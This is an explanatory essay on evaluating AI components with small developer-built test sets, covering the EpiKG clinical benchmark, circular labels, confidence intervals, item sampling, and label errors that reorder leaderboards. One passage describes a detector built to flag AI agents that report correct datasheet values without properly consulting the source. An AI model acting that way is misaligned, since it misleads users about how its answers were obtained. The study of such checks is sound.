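*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) records a developer's ratings alongside other people's in unusual detail. Stinard, an emergency physician, built EpiKG, a system that helps language models answer questions about hospital patients. It marks each fact in a patient's record as, for example, present, denied or part of a relative's history, and selects facts according to the type of question. Stinard also designed the test of 400 questions about the real records of 43 patients, generated the first reference answers with a program, and corrected 54 of them.

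The main comparison is between Claude Opus 4.6 with EpiKG and the same model with nothing retrieved from the record. Stinard reports the gain in correct answers in several ways:

| Who judged the answers | Questions | Model alone | With EpiKG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-matching program | 362 | 22.9% | 62.4% | 39.5 |
| Stinard, blinded | 120 | 27.5% | 62.5% | 35.0 |
| Majority of three physicians, including Stinard | 50 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 24.0 |
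| Both outside physicians | 50 | 24.0% | 46.0% | 22.0 |

The last gain has a 95% interval of 5.1 to 31.5 points. The rows cover different sets of questions and use different rules for counting an answer as correct, so the column does not isolate the effect of gradually removing the author.

The first two rows seem to describe different versions of EpiKG. The version behind the 39.5 points had to work out the type of each question, and a keyword-matching program marked only 9 of its 30 answers correct on questions about changes in a patient's medication or condition. The same program marked 15 out of 15 such answers correct for the version that Stinard audited, which was probably the one that received the question type in advance.

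Comparing scores for the same answers is more informative. On the 120 audited questions, EpiKG's gain was 44.2 points when scored by the keyword program and 35.0 when scored by Stinard, so the program was more favourable to EpiKG than EpiKG's own developer was. The program looked for words such as "current" without checking what the answer said about them. If the reference answer said that a condition was currently active, "not found in current records" could count as correct. This rule favoured EpiKG's answers because they often repeated the question's terms, while the model alone tended to answer that it lacked information.

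All three physicians rated the same answers to the other set of 50 questions:

| Who had to accept the answer | Model alone | With EpiKG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 |
| Outside senior physician | 24% | 54% | 30 |
| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| Both outside physicians | 24% | 46% | 22 |
| Either outside physician | 64% | 74% | 10 |

Stinard's own gain is 36 points here, almost the same as the 35 in the audit of 120 questions. The change of questions therefore probably explains little of the fall from 35.0 to 24.0. The other raters and the majority rule explain more of it.

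Leaving out Stinard's ratings lowers the gain only from 24 to 22 points, but it also changes the rule from approval by two of three raters to approval by both outside physicians. If approval by either outside physician is enough, the gain is 10 points. The average of the two physicians' separate gains is 16 points. All three of these figures exclude Stinard's ratings, and the interval around the 22-point gain doesn't account for the choice among them. Stinard had calculated the 22-point gain as a secondary check and made it the main result only after outside reviewers objected to his overlapping roles. No public registration had fixed that choice in advance.

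According to the published counts, the outside physicians disagreed on 20 answers from the model alone and 14 from EpiKG. Stinard accepted 8 of the 20 and 9 of the 14. The higher acceptance rate for EpiKG could reflect a preference for it, or its disputed answers may have been better. With so few answers, the difference could also be chance.

The resident's gain of 2 points doesn't show that EpiKG is useless. The resident called 65 of the 100 answers correct, compared with 46 for Stinard and 39 for the other physician, and rarely used "partially correct". Accepting most borderline answers from both sides narrows the difference between them. Stinard calculates that the resident's ratings could have missed a true gain of up to about 22 points. But Stinard describes the resident as the only rater with no previous relationship to the author, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result as careless.

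The two outside physicians agreed less with each other (kappa 0.36) than with Stinard (0.43 and 0.49). Stinard suggests that the author's own influence on the other raters may explain this, but chance could also explain differences this small. Either way, agreement was modest, so the size of the gain depends on who judges the answers.

The physicians didn't know which system had produced each answer, and the order was random. But EpiKG's answers could be more structured than the model's own, so its developer may often have recognised them, as Stinard acknowledges. Rewriting all the answers in one format before the ratings could have reduced this problem, but it might also have changed their content.

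### Wrong reference answers

Stinard's audit also found that 56% of the reference answers were less than fully correct. The outside physicians put the figure at 61 to 64%. Similar totals don't guarantee that they objected to the same answers. In one passage, *ClinicalBench* reports a kappa of 0.615 for agreement on whether the references were correct, but in another it says that nobody formally measured that agreement.

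The most common cause was the program that had generated the references. It treated "history of heart failure" as a condition that had gone away, but doctors usually use the phrase for a chronic one. Defective references generally made EpiKG's benefit look smaller. Where Stinard judged the reference correct, the gain in the author's ratings was 41.4 points instead of 35.0.

The questions about what had changed between hospital stays were an exception. All their reference answers in the audit were defective, largely because they did not distinguish drugs given in hospital from discharge prescriptions. The keyword program still marked all 15 of EpiKG's audited answers as correct. Stinard rated none of the 15 fully correct and about half partly correct, so EpiKG's answers shared errors with the reference answers.

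The developer found them, and Stinard then excluded this type of question from the keyword result. A rater with a stake in the result who reads carefully can therefore rate a system more harshly than automatic scoring does. The developer's expertise is a good reason to have them examine the answers, as long as theirs isn't the only judgment.

But more raters don't fix a weak comparison. The physicians compared EpiKG only with a model that had nothing retrieved from the record. EpiKG scored 8.8 points higher than an ordinary system for retrieving passages from the records, but that gain was measured by keyword matching, and no physician rated the comparison.

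### When the labels use the component's own rule

Gherkin is a near-English notation for software tests, in which a step might read "the response status is 200 OK". Teams often write the same step in several ways, which makes the tests harder to maintain. In *Déjà Vu at Scale*, Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026) built detectors for such duplicates. One compares the meaning of two steps using numerical representations from a language model, and another counts the edits needed to turn one step into the other.

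The three researchers labelled 1,020 pairs of steps using written rules. Several of the rules for labelling a pair as duplicates required minimum values of the same similarity scores that the detectors used. Every pair labelled as a duplicate had a meaning score of at least 0.80. The meaning-based detector, with a threshold of 0.82, found all the duplicates and had an F1 score of 0.906.

Two common checks failed to reveal the problem. All three researchers independently labelled the same 60 pairs, and their kappa was 0.84 because they were following the same rules. They also chose the threshold on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. The average F1 score was again 0.906. This shows that the threshold didn't suit only the pairs used to choose it, but the labels for the held-out pairs came from the same rules.

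Mughal and colleagues therefore relabelled every pair with new rules that used no similarity scores from the detectors. The label changed for 271 pairs, more than a quarter, and so did the ranking of the methods:

| Method | F1, original rules | F1, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| Few edits | 0.862 | 0.822 |
| Shared words | 0.761 | 0.979 |
| Shared fragments of words | 0.799 | 0.755 |

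The simple comparison of shared words jumped to first place because the new rules were largely about shared words. Mughal and colleagues point this out, and they treat the edit-counting detector's score of 0.822 as their most trustworthy result. That score changed less than their other detectors' scores, but the aim is to find steps that a maintainer would merge. Neither set of labels records what maintainers would decide, so neither shows which method best finds such steps.

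Developers can build the same circularity into errors they plant. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe a detector meant to flag AI agents that report correct values from technical datasheets without properly consulting them. Its two rules check only which tools the agent used. To test it, Ye and Lin created 50 faulty runs by withholding those tools, and the detector caught all 50. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design. They also produced runs in which the agent used all the right tools on the wrong document, which the rules can't catch.

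They tested a second component, which assigns causes to failed runs, against the labels of someone who had not helped to develop it and could not see its output. The component agreed with this person on 24 of 27 runs (89%), but 21 of the 27 had no problem, and it caught only three of the six that did. Six runs are too few to estimate sensitivity well, but they do show that the component misses some problems. The 50 planted faults could not have shown this for the detector.

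### What a blind developer still brings

Blinding does not change what the developer thinks the task is. Suppose the developer believes that a summary sentence is supported if its names, dates and numbers match the source, and the checker's instructions reflect this belief. Among 100 real sentences, 12 turn "may" into "will", and the company's customers would consider all 12 unsupported. Even without seeing the checker's verdicts, the developer labels these 12 as supported, and the checker passes them for the same reason. If the checker matches 92 of the developer's labels, including these 12, and the other 88 labels are right, the 92% agreement corresponds to only 80% accuracy by the customers' standard.

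Developers can't be completely blind when they label items they wrote themselves. Someone who wrote a sentence to be unsupported knows the intended answer, and may remember which kinds of sentence the checker usually gets wrong. Finalizing the labels before the first run prevents the checker's verdicts from influencing them, but the developer's intention for each item can still influence its label.

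A colleague might notice the 12 sentences, but probably not if the developer tells them that only names, dates and numbers count. Without guidance, though, raters may apply different standards. Stinard replaced a planned ten-item practice round for the physicians with written instructions, and the resident still accepted far more answers than the others did.

The colleague could first label some sentences knowing only what customers use the summaries for, then read the developer's instructions. Disagreements from the first round could reveal that the developer has misunderstood the task. Any that remain after the colleague reads the instructions are more likely to be mistakes or close calls.

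## What a small controlled evaluation can establish

Even if all 60 of the developer's labels are correct, a score of 57, or 95%, is only an estimate of the checker's long-run accuracy on such items. A checker that is right 90% of the time could easily score 57, and so could one that is right 98% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this score runs from about 86% to 98%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the checker's true accuracy.

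### Calculating the interval

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. For the checker, it gives 89.5% to 100.5%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is about three points too high. For 20 right out of 20, the formula gives 100% to 100%, even though 20 items cannot remove all uncertainty.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why the formula fails. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a symmetrical bell curve. With few items and a score near 100%, the curve is lopsided because there is little room above the score and plenty below. The formula also uses the score to estimate how much scores vary, so a perfect score produces an estimate of zero variation.

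Other methods avoid these problems:

| Method | 57 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 89.5% to 100.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 86.3% to 98.3% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 86.1% to 99.0% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 86.3% to 98.2% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The exact method is easiest to follow for a perfect score. A component with accuracy a gets 20 items right in a row with probability a²⁰, which is 2.5% when a is 83.2%. At any lower accuracy, a perfect score would be even less likely. So Lin and colleagues' detector found all 20 real errors in its sample of peer reviews, but its long-run recall could be as low as 83%.

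Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small test sets for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also did poorly. If a component got every item right, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider exact intervals somewhat too wide.

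The intervals get wider when the developer splits the score into sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 28 out of 30 (Wilson interval 79% to 98%), and specificity was 29 out of 30 (83% to 99%). The uncertainty about specificity matters most in use. If 2% of customers' sentences are unsupported and sensitivity is exactly 93.3%, precision could be anywhere from 10% to 76% across the specificity interval.

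All these intervals assume that the items are independent. If the developer wrote 12 passages and five sentences about each, one confusing passage could cause several mistakes. If results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.25, the 60 items contain about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the Wilson interval for a score of 95% widens to between 81% and 99%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size.

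### Items and raters that nobody sampled

The interval of 86% to 98% describes how the checker would do on more items that the same developer wrote and labelled in the same way. It doesn't describe how the checker would do on customers' sentences, because the developer did not draw the 60 items from them.

Psychologists who study language have made a similar mistake. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster, on average, than 20 verbs. A statistical test can show that other people would probably read these nouns faster too. The mistake is to conclude from this test that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, which also depends on thousands of words that nobody tested. In 1973, Herbert Clark described this as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the test treats the chosen words as the only ones of interest (a fixed effect) rather than as a sample from a larger set (a random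 effect). Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests produced false differences at least ten times as often as they should, so a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time could be wrong half the time.

Running the summary checker five times on the same 60 items produces 300 verdicts on only 60 sentences, just as adding more people to the reading experiment adds responses but no new sentences.

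Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found this problem in a test of language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues saw as a sign of weak logical reasoning. But the 5,000 variants came from only 100 problems. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between the original problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

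The other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small decline. The decline in so many models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were all tested on the same 100 problems, and any peculiarity of those problems could have affected them all.

The developer's test also uses one fixed rater. The developer can estimate from the 60 items how much results vary between items, but can't estimate from one rater how much they vary between raters. Any interval calculated from these labels will leave out the uncertainty due to raters, even if the developer adds more items.

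### Experiments that need not generalise

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the criticism that they did not generalise to real life. He argued that researchers often don't intend them to. An experiment may test a prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or it may show "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

The developer's items can serve both purposes. Suppose the developer suspects that the checker only compares names and numbers. This theory predicts that the checker will pass the sentence "The museum will close" when the source says only that the museum may close. An invented museum works as well as a real one for this test, because the prediction applies to both.

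Mook also argued that artificial conditions can sometimes make a generalisation more convincing. If the checker misses the change from "may" to "will" in a two-line passage with no distracting text, it will probably miss the same change in a 40-page contract. Catching the change in the short passage is much weaker evidence that the checker would catch it in the contract.

None of this helps a developer who reports that the checker is 95% accurate for customers, because that is a prediction about real use and the test items were artificial. The philosopher Julian Reiss thinks that asking whether an experimental result has external validity, meaning whether it holds outside the experiment, encourages poor reasoning. He proposes reasoning from evidence about the system of interest instead. The developer would then start with what customers' summaries contain and ask which of the test results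 bear on them.

The developer might use the 60 items to support several claims, which this table lists from the easiest to the hardest:

| Claim | What the controlled set contributes | What more the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can fail in this way | One clear failure | A second opinion on the label |
| A change fixed or broke these cases | Results before and after on the same items | Repeated runs, if verdicts vary |
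| One factor changes the verdict | Pairs that differ only in that factor | Varied passages and checks for side effects |
| One checker beats another on these items | Both checkers' verdicts on every item | Labels that don't favour either checker |
| The checker has a certain accuracy in use | Possible weaknesses to look for | A sample of customers' sentences and labels that reflect customers' needs |

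### Showing that a failure exists

One test item can be enough to prove that a component has a weakness. The main risk is that the item's label is wrong, but asking a colleague to check it takes a minute.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a method called CheckList around this kind of evidence. It adapts a practice from software engineering, where programmers test separate functions of a program without looking at its code. The tester lists the abilities that a language task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and then writes up to three types of test for each:

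- A minimum functionality test contains simple items with known answers. For a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, one such item is "The food is not poor".
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline shouldn't make the program judge it more positive.

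Invariance and directional tests don't need a reference label for each item, so they avoid some of the problems with a single rater. But the tester still has to decide which changes are harmless. For the summary checker, readers can disagree about whether deleting "about" from "about 200 people" is harmless or an error.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The researchers then spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's program, which had many customers and had already been tested extensively. The team thought of around 30 tests, and the group had time to implement about 20. These revealed many bugs the team had not known about.

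Such failures don't show how often a component fails in use. BERT, a research model in the same study, was wrong on 85% of the hand-written sentences with a negation at the end. But it was right on 91.5% of the sentences with some kind of negation in a collection of film reviews. The hand-written test revealed a real weakness, but treating its score as BERT's general accuracy on negation would have been far too pessimistic.

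Passing a small test is weaker evidence than failing one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe programs that passed their fairness tests as "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Because of sampling error, a checker that catches 20 out of 20 changed dates could still miss one in six in the long run. The tester may also never have thought of the kind of case that causes trouble.

An experiment with 18 people who had experience in language technology suggests that a lack of ideas matters more than a lack of items. They had two hours to find bugs in a model that recognises duplicate questions:

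| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities to test | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates for generating cases | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

These are averages for six people per group. The list of abilities more than doubled the number of serious bugs they found. The templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which could be chance in groups this small. To find failures, a developer with only an afternoon should probably think of new kinds of error before writing more items of the same kind.

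### Fixed and broken cases

If the checker's score rises from 52 to 57 out of 60 after a change, the new version may have fixed five cases and broken none, or fixed eight and broken three. The score doesn't distinguish these outcomes, but the second leaves the developer with three new problems to look into, so it is better to list the fixed and broken cases than to report only the score.

The developer has tested all 60 cases, so a claim about those cases needs no confidence interval. Claiming that the new version is also better on similar items requires statistics. If the two versions were equally good, five changed verdicts would all favor the same version one time in 16, and a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur more than one time in five. If the developer made the change while looking at these items, even a lopsided split may come from instructions that help only with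 them.

A checker based on a language model may also give different verdicts on different runs. Suppose it gets an item right on 70% of runs. Even if the developer changes nothing, there is a 21% chance that it will be wrong on the first run and right on the second. The developer can avoid mistaking this for a fix by running both versions several times on every item whose verdict changed.

Even repeated runs can give a false impression of consistency. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models rate the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated ratings were identical, character for character, because the service that passed on the requests was saving the first reply and sending it again.

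### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair is two items that differ in one respect, like the museum sentences with and without "a year late". Those words make the sentence longer as well as unsupported, so a checker that flags it could be reacting to its length. A third version, "The museum opened in 1974, after building work", is about as long, and the source supports it. If the checker flags only the version with "a year late", length is probably not the reason.

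The developer could also test whether the position of a fact matters. Suppose there are 20 pairs of ten-sentence passages with the same sentences, but the fact that the checker needs comes first in one version and last in the other. These results are invented:

| Checker's verdicts on the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right on both | 10 |
| Right only when the fact comes first | 9 |
| Right only when the fact comes last | 1 |

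If position made no difference, the ten pairs with different results would split this unevenly only about 2% of the time. So 20 pairs are enough to show that position matters for passages like these. Twenty unrelated passages with the fact first and another 20 with it last would give weaker evidence, because one group might be harder.

Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, point out that experimenters can control differences between items by matching them, which answers part of Clark's criticism. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary of the resulting advice, an ordinary test is sufficient after careful matching, and Clark's correction is for experiments where matching is impossible or doubtful. But matching can't show that an effect is equally strong in other material. The position of a fact could matter a lot in passages about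 museums and very little in contracts with clear headings. The developer should therefore use many kinds of passage, even though each pair is a fair comparison.

It is also easy to change more than one thing by accident. The variants of mathematics problems that Długosz and colleagues examined were meant to differ from the originals only on the surface. But contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, the variants also contained larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder. Accounting for the larger numbers explained the significant result in four of the eight models. Five of the eight also showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats. Most of the significant changes therefore depended on the arithmetic or the prompt, and are weak evidence of a general inability to reason.

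Tests that increase difficulty in steps raise a similar question. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had models extract information from scientific papers. The easiest tasks required one detail, such as the place of a study, while one of the hardest required five linked details: two variables, the statistical method, the conditions and the size of the effect. Performance fell sharply as the number of linked details grew. Tan and colleagues conclude that models have trouble connecting details correctly, but a longer record also has more places for an ordinary mistake. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time and a record counts only when all five are correct, it will get 59% of records right, even if connecting the details adds no difficulty.

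### Comparing two systems with the same flawed labels

Developers often defend a flawed test set by saying they use it only to compare systems. They argue that the better system should still score higher because every system is graded against the same wrong labels.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, worked out when this is true for tasks with two possible answers. Only the items on which exactly one system is right can affect the comparison. On all other items the two systems give the same answer, so they get the same mark whatever the label is. Call the more accurate system A and the other one B, and write:

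- u for the share of items on which only A is right, and q for the accuracy of the labels on those items.
- v for the share on which only B is right, and r for the accuracy of the labels on those items.

A's true lead is u − v, but its expected lead in the test is:

(2q − 1)u − (2r − 1)v

If the labels are equally accurate on both groups of items, and better than a coin toss, A still leads, but by less, as with the single rater whose mistakes were independent. The defence also works if the labels are more accurate on the items that only A gets right, but it can fail if they are less accurate on those items.

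Suppose a company compares two summary checkers on 100 sentences. Checker A is better at noticing when "may" has become "will". The developer misses five of these changes and labels those sentences as supported, but labels the rest correctly.

| Which checker is right | Sentences | Correct labels | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Only A | 12 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
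| Only B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 83 | 89 |

A is right on 88 sentences and B on 84, but A scores 83 and B scores 89, so the worse checker wins by six points. This happens even though the labels are 95% accurate and the same for both checkers. Each of the five wrong labels takes a point from A and gives one to B, and three of them would have been enough to reverse A's lead of four. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on programs that work out which meaning of a word a writer intended, describes the same problem in real benchmarks. When the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few per cent of wrong labels can decide their order.

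Sharing perfect labels doesn't guarantee the right order either, because the case mix may favour one checker. Take the accuracies from the first worked example for one checker, and invent another that is worse at single facts but better at everything else:

| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in one place | 98% | 94% |
| Facts from different places | 85% | 88% |
| Certainty or emphasis | 70% | 80% |
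| Score with the probe set's mix | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Score with the customers' mix | 83.1% | 86.8% |

The first checker does better than the second on the probe set but worse on customers' sentences. If one checker were better at all three types, changing the mix of types could not reverse their order. So it helps to compare the checkers on each type separately, if there are enough items of each. Written items can also favour one checker within a type, as model-written questions changed the order of the models in Gill and colleagues' study.

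Small test sets can also rank checkers in the wrong order by chance. If a developer tested checkers A and B on 60 randomly chosen sentences with perfect labels, B would score higher about one time in five. Random mistakes in 10% of the labels would raise this only to about one in four. A few mistakes that all favour B are much more likely to reverse the ranking than a larger number of random ones.

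### Evidence from larger benchmarks

The best evidence for the defence comes from image recognition. For many years, researchers compared programs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of whether the results depended on that collection. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories. They chose its images from the web only because the text next to them resembled a category, so the labels were less reliable. When the researchers trained popular model designs on ImageNot, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The institute's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but accuracies do not.

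But the researchers had trained every design from scratch on ImageNot, whereas developers usually compare finished components that may have been prepared very differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that even benchmarks meant to measure similar skills rank language models in contradictory orders. The rankings agreed better when every model first received the same training for the benchmark. ImageNot is also far larger than a 60-item set, so sampling error had much less effect.

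A study of database queries shows how badly shared labels can distort a ranking. The systems in it turn a question in ordinary English into SQL, a language for querying databases, and a benchmark called BIRD compares their results with those of queries that people wrote. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of 498 examples. They then took 100 random examples from a larger part of the benchmark, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Several systems changed places dramatically:

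| System | Rank before corrections | Rank after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | Tied for 1 |
| CHESS | 7 | Tied for 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. Two of the examples show how the original labels had favoured SFT CodeS-15B. The person who wrote the reference query had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake, so the benchmark marked it correct and marked CHESS wrong.

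Wrong labels may not explain all of the changes. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 of the questions, so the systems were answering a partly different test. They revised each example until it passed review by a program based on OpenAI's o3, and the corrected answers may share some of that model's tendencies. With only 100 examples, a few items can also move a system several places in the ranking. Still, one system rose 19 points and another fell four, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong labels affect all systems equally.

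Correcting ImageNet's labels also affected some models more than others. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that language models that can process images gained the most from new labels, about 5 to 6%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if originally mislabelled images became 6% more common.

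Similar problems arise when a rater scores written answers instead of labelling items in advance. A rater who is equally strict with every system doesn't change their order, but a rater who likes one system's style does. Anand measured this with language models as raters and derived a limit on how reliable one rater's comparisons can be:

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from raters favouring different systems)

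The number of items doesn't appear in this formula, so adding items can't raise the limit. A limit of 1 would mean that one rater's preferences didn't matter. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the limit was 0.60 with a varied panel of nine raters and 0.80 with six current models. It rose to 0.99 when the raters chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. But systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so the order has to be balanced. A developer who rates alone can't calculate such a limit, because the calculation requires at least two raters.

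The system at the top of a ranking has usually been lucky, like the best of the developer's ten wordings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck had added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on each of 14 benchmarks.

### Accuracy in use

A controlled set can sometimes put an upper limit on accuracy in use, but hardly ever a lower one. Suppose the checker catches only two of 20 written errors in which "may" became "will". If a quarter of the unsupported sentences in customers' summaries are of this kind, and the natural ones are no easier to catch than the written ones, sensitivity in use will be at most about 78%, even if the checker catches everything else. Allowing for sampling error in the 20 items raises this limit to about 83%. To set a lower limit, the developer would need to know every kind of error in customers' summaries and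 how well the checker catches each of them there. Even the upper limit depends on the one-quarter figure, which the developer can get only by reading customers' summaries.

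## Better estimates on a small budget

The developer of the summary checker can improve the evaluation considerably without a large labelling project. The table lists six changes, ordered roughly from least to most work. The amounts of work are guesses for the invented company.

| Change | Extra work | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the checker, then score it on new items | None beyond the new items | Scores that rise because the developer adjusted the checker to the test | Items that reflect the developer's idea of the task |
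| Hide the checker's verdicts from the rater | Minutes | Labels that drift towards the verdicts | A mistaken rule that rater and checker share |
| Have someone who has not seen the checker write items | An afternoon | Items that match the checker's instructions | Written errors that are easier than natural ones |
| Have a second person label some of the items | An hour or two | One person's unusual standard going unnoticed | Mistakes that both people make |
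| Reweight written items to natural shares | Half a day of sorting real sentences by type | The wrong mix of types | Differences between written and natural items of one type |
| Label a random sample of real sentences | Several days | Both the wrong mix and the artificial items | Too few errors, and any faults in the labels |

Freezing works only with items the developer has not already used to improve the checker. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, show how much such a test can reveal. They had language models write tests for programming-contest problems, altered the tests' inputs, and selected tests that exposed many faulty programs. The expected output for each test came from a single program the contest had accepted. Measured against these outputs, altering the inputs raised the fault-detection score by 10.6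 to 13.4 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues then froze the selected tests and ran the other accepted programs on them. They removed any test on which one of these programs failed or gave a different output, and did not replace it. The gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Most of the original gain had come from relying on one program's answers, much as a checker's score can depend on one rater's labels.

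Reweighting requires the developer to sort real sentences by type but not to label them. Suppose the natural shares are those of the earlier example: 20% depend on one fact, 50% combine facts and 30% involve certainty or emphasis. The developer's 60 items contain 48, 9 and 3 of these types, and the checker gets 47, 8 and 2 right. Its plain score is 95%, but its reweighted score is:

0.2 × 47/48 + 0.5 × 8/9 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 84%

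Each item about certainty or emphasis now counts 24 times as much as a one-fact item. If the checker had got all three of those items right instead of two, the result would have been 94%. Because the weights are so uneven, the 60 items contain roughly as much information as 17 equally weighted ones, so the developer should also write more items of the neglected types.

### Estimating recall when errors are rare

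A random sample of real sentences needs no such weights, but it will contain few errors. Suppose the checker has processed 10,000 sentences from customers' summaries and flagged 300. A random sample of 300 sentences would include only about nine flagged ones. The raters therefore label separate random samples of flagged and passed sentences, shuffled together so that they can't tell which ones the checker flagged.

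| Checker's verdict | Sentences | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 200 | 2 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 62 | 277 |

Estimated precision is 60%, and estimated recall is 180/277, or 65%. The raters labelled a third of the flagged sentences but only one in 48 of the others. Ignoring this difference would give a recall of 60/62, or 97%.

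The recall estimate is based on two missed errors. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 200 is about 0.12% to 3.6%, or 12 to 346 errors among the passed sentences. Recall could therefore be from 34% to 94%, even if exactly 180 of the flagged sentences are errors.

Sampling the groups separately mainly narrows the interval for precision, which runs from 50% to 70%. With only nine flags, five of them correct, it would have run from 21% to 86%. Narrowing the interval for recall requires labelling more passed sentences. If the raters labelled 600 and found six errors, that interval would run from 46% to 83%.

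Labelling more of the sentences where the checker was least sure can find many more missed errors to learn from, but still leave recall uncertain. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind, which collects more human labels where automatic predictions are more uncertain and then weights the results accordingly. Suppose 700 of the passed sentences were close to the checker's threshold. The raters label 100 of these and find 12 errors, then label 100 of the other 9,000 and find none. Zero out of 100 is still consistent with 326 errors among the 9,000, so recall could be as low as 31%.

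Mistaken labels matter most among the passed sentences, because each label there represents 48.5 sentences, compared with three among the flagged ones. Estimated recall would rise from 65% to 79% if one of the two errors found there was a supported sentence, and fall to 55% if the raters overlooked one error.

A second person should therefore relabel some of the passed sentences, because rechecking only the two known errors can't reveal any that the first person missed. Suppose two people both label 20 of the flagged sentences and 40 of the passed ones, and disagree on five of the flagged and one of the passed. Even at the lower rate of one in 40, they would disagree on about five of the 200 passed sentences, which is more than the two errors on which the estimate rests.

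### More items or more raters

Giving a sentence a second label takes time that could go to a new sentence. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with simulations based on datasets in which many people had labelled the same items. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another that was slightly worse. For each budget (the number of items times the number of raters per item), they checked how reliably the better model scored higher.

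The table shows the smallest budget at which the two models could be told apart and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy compares a model's answers with the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers, so it distinguishes a 90-to-10 split from a 60-to-40 one.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
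|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
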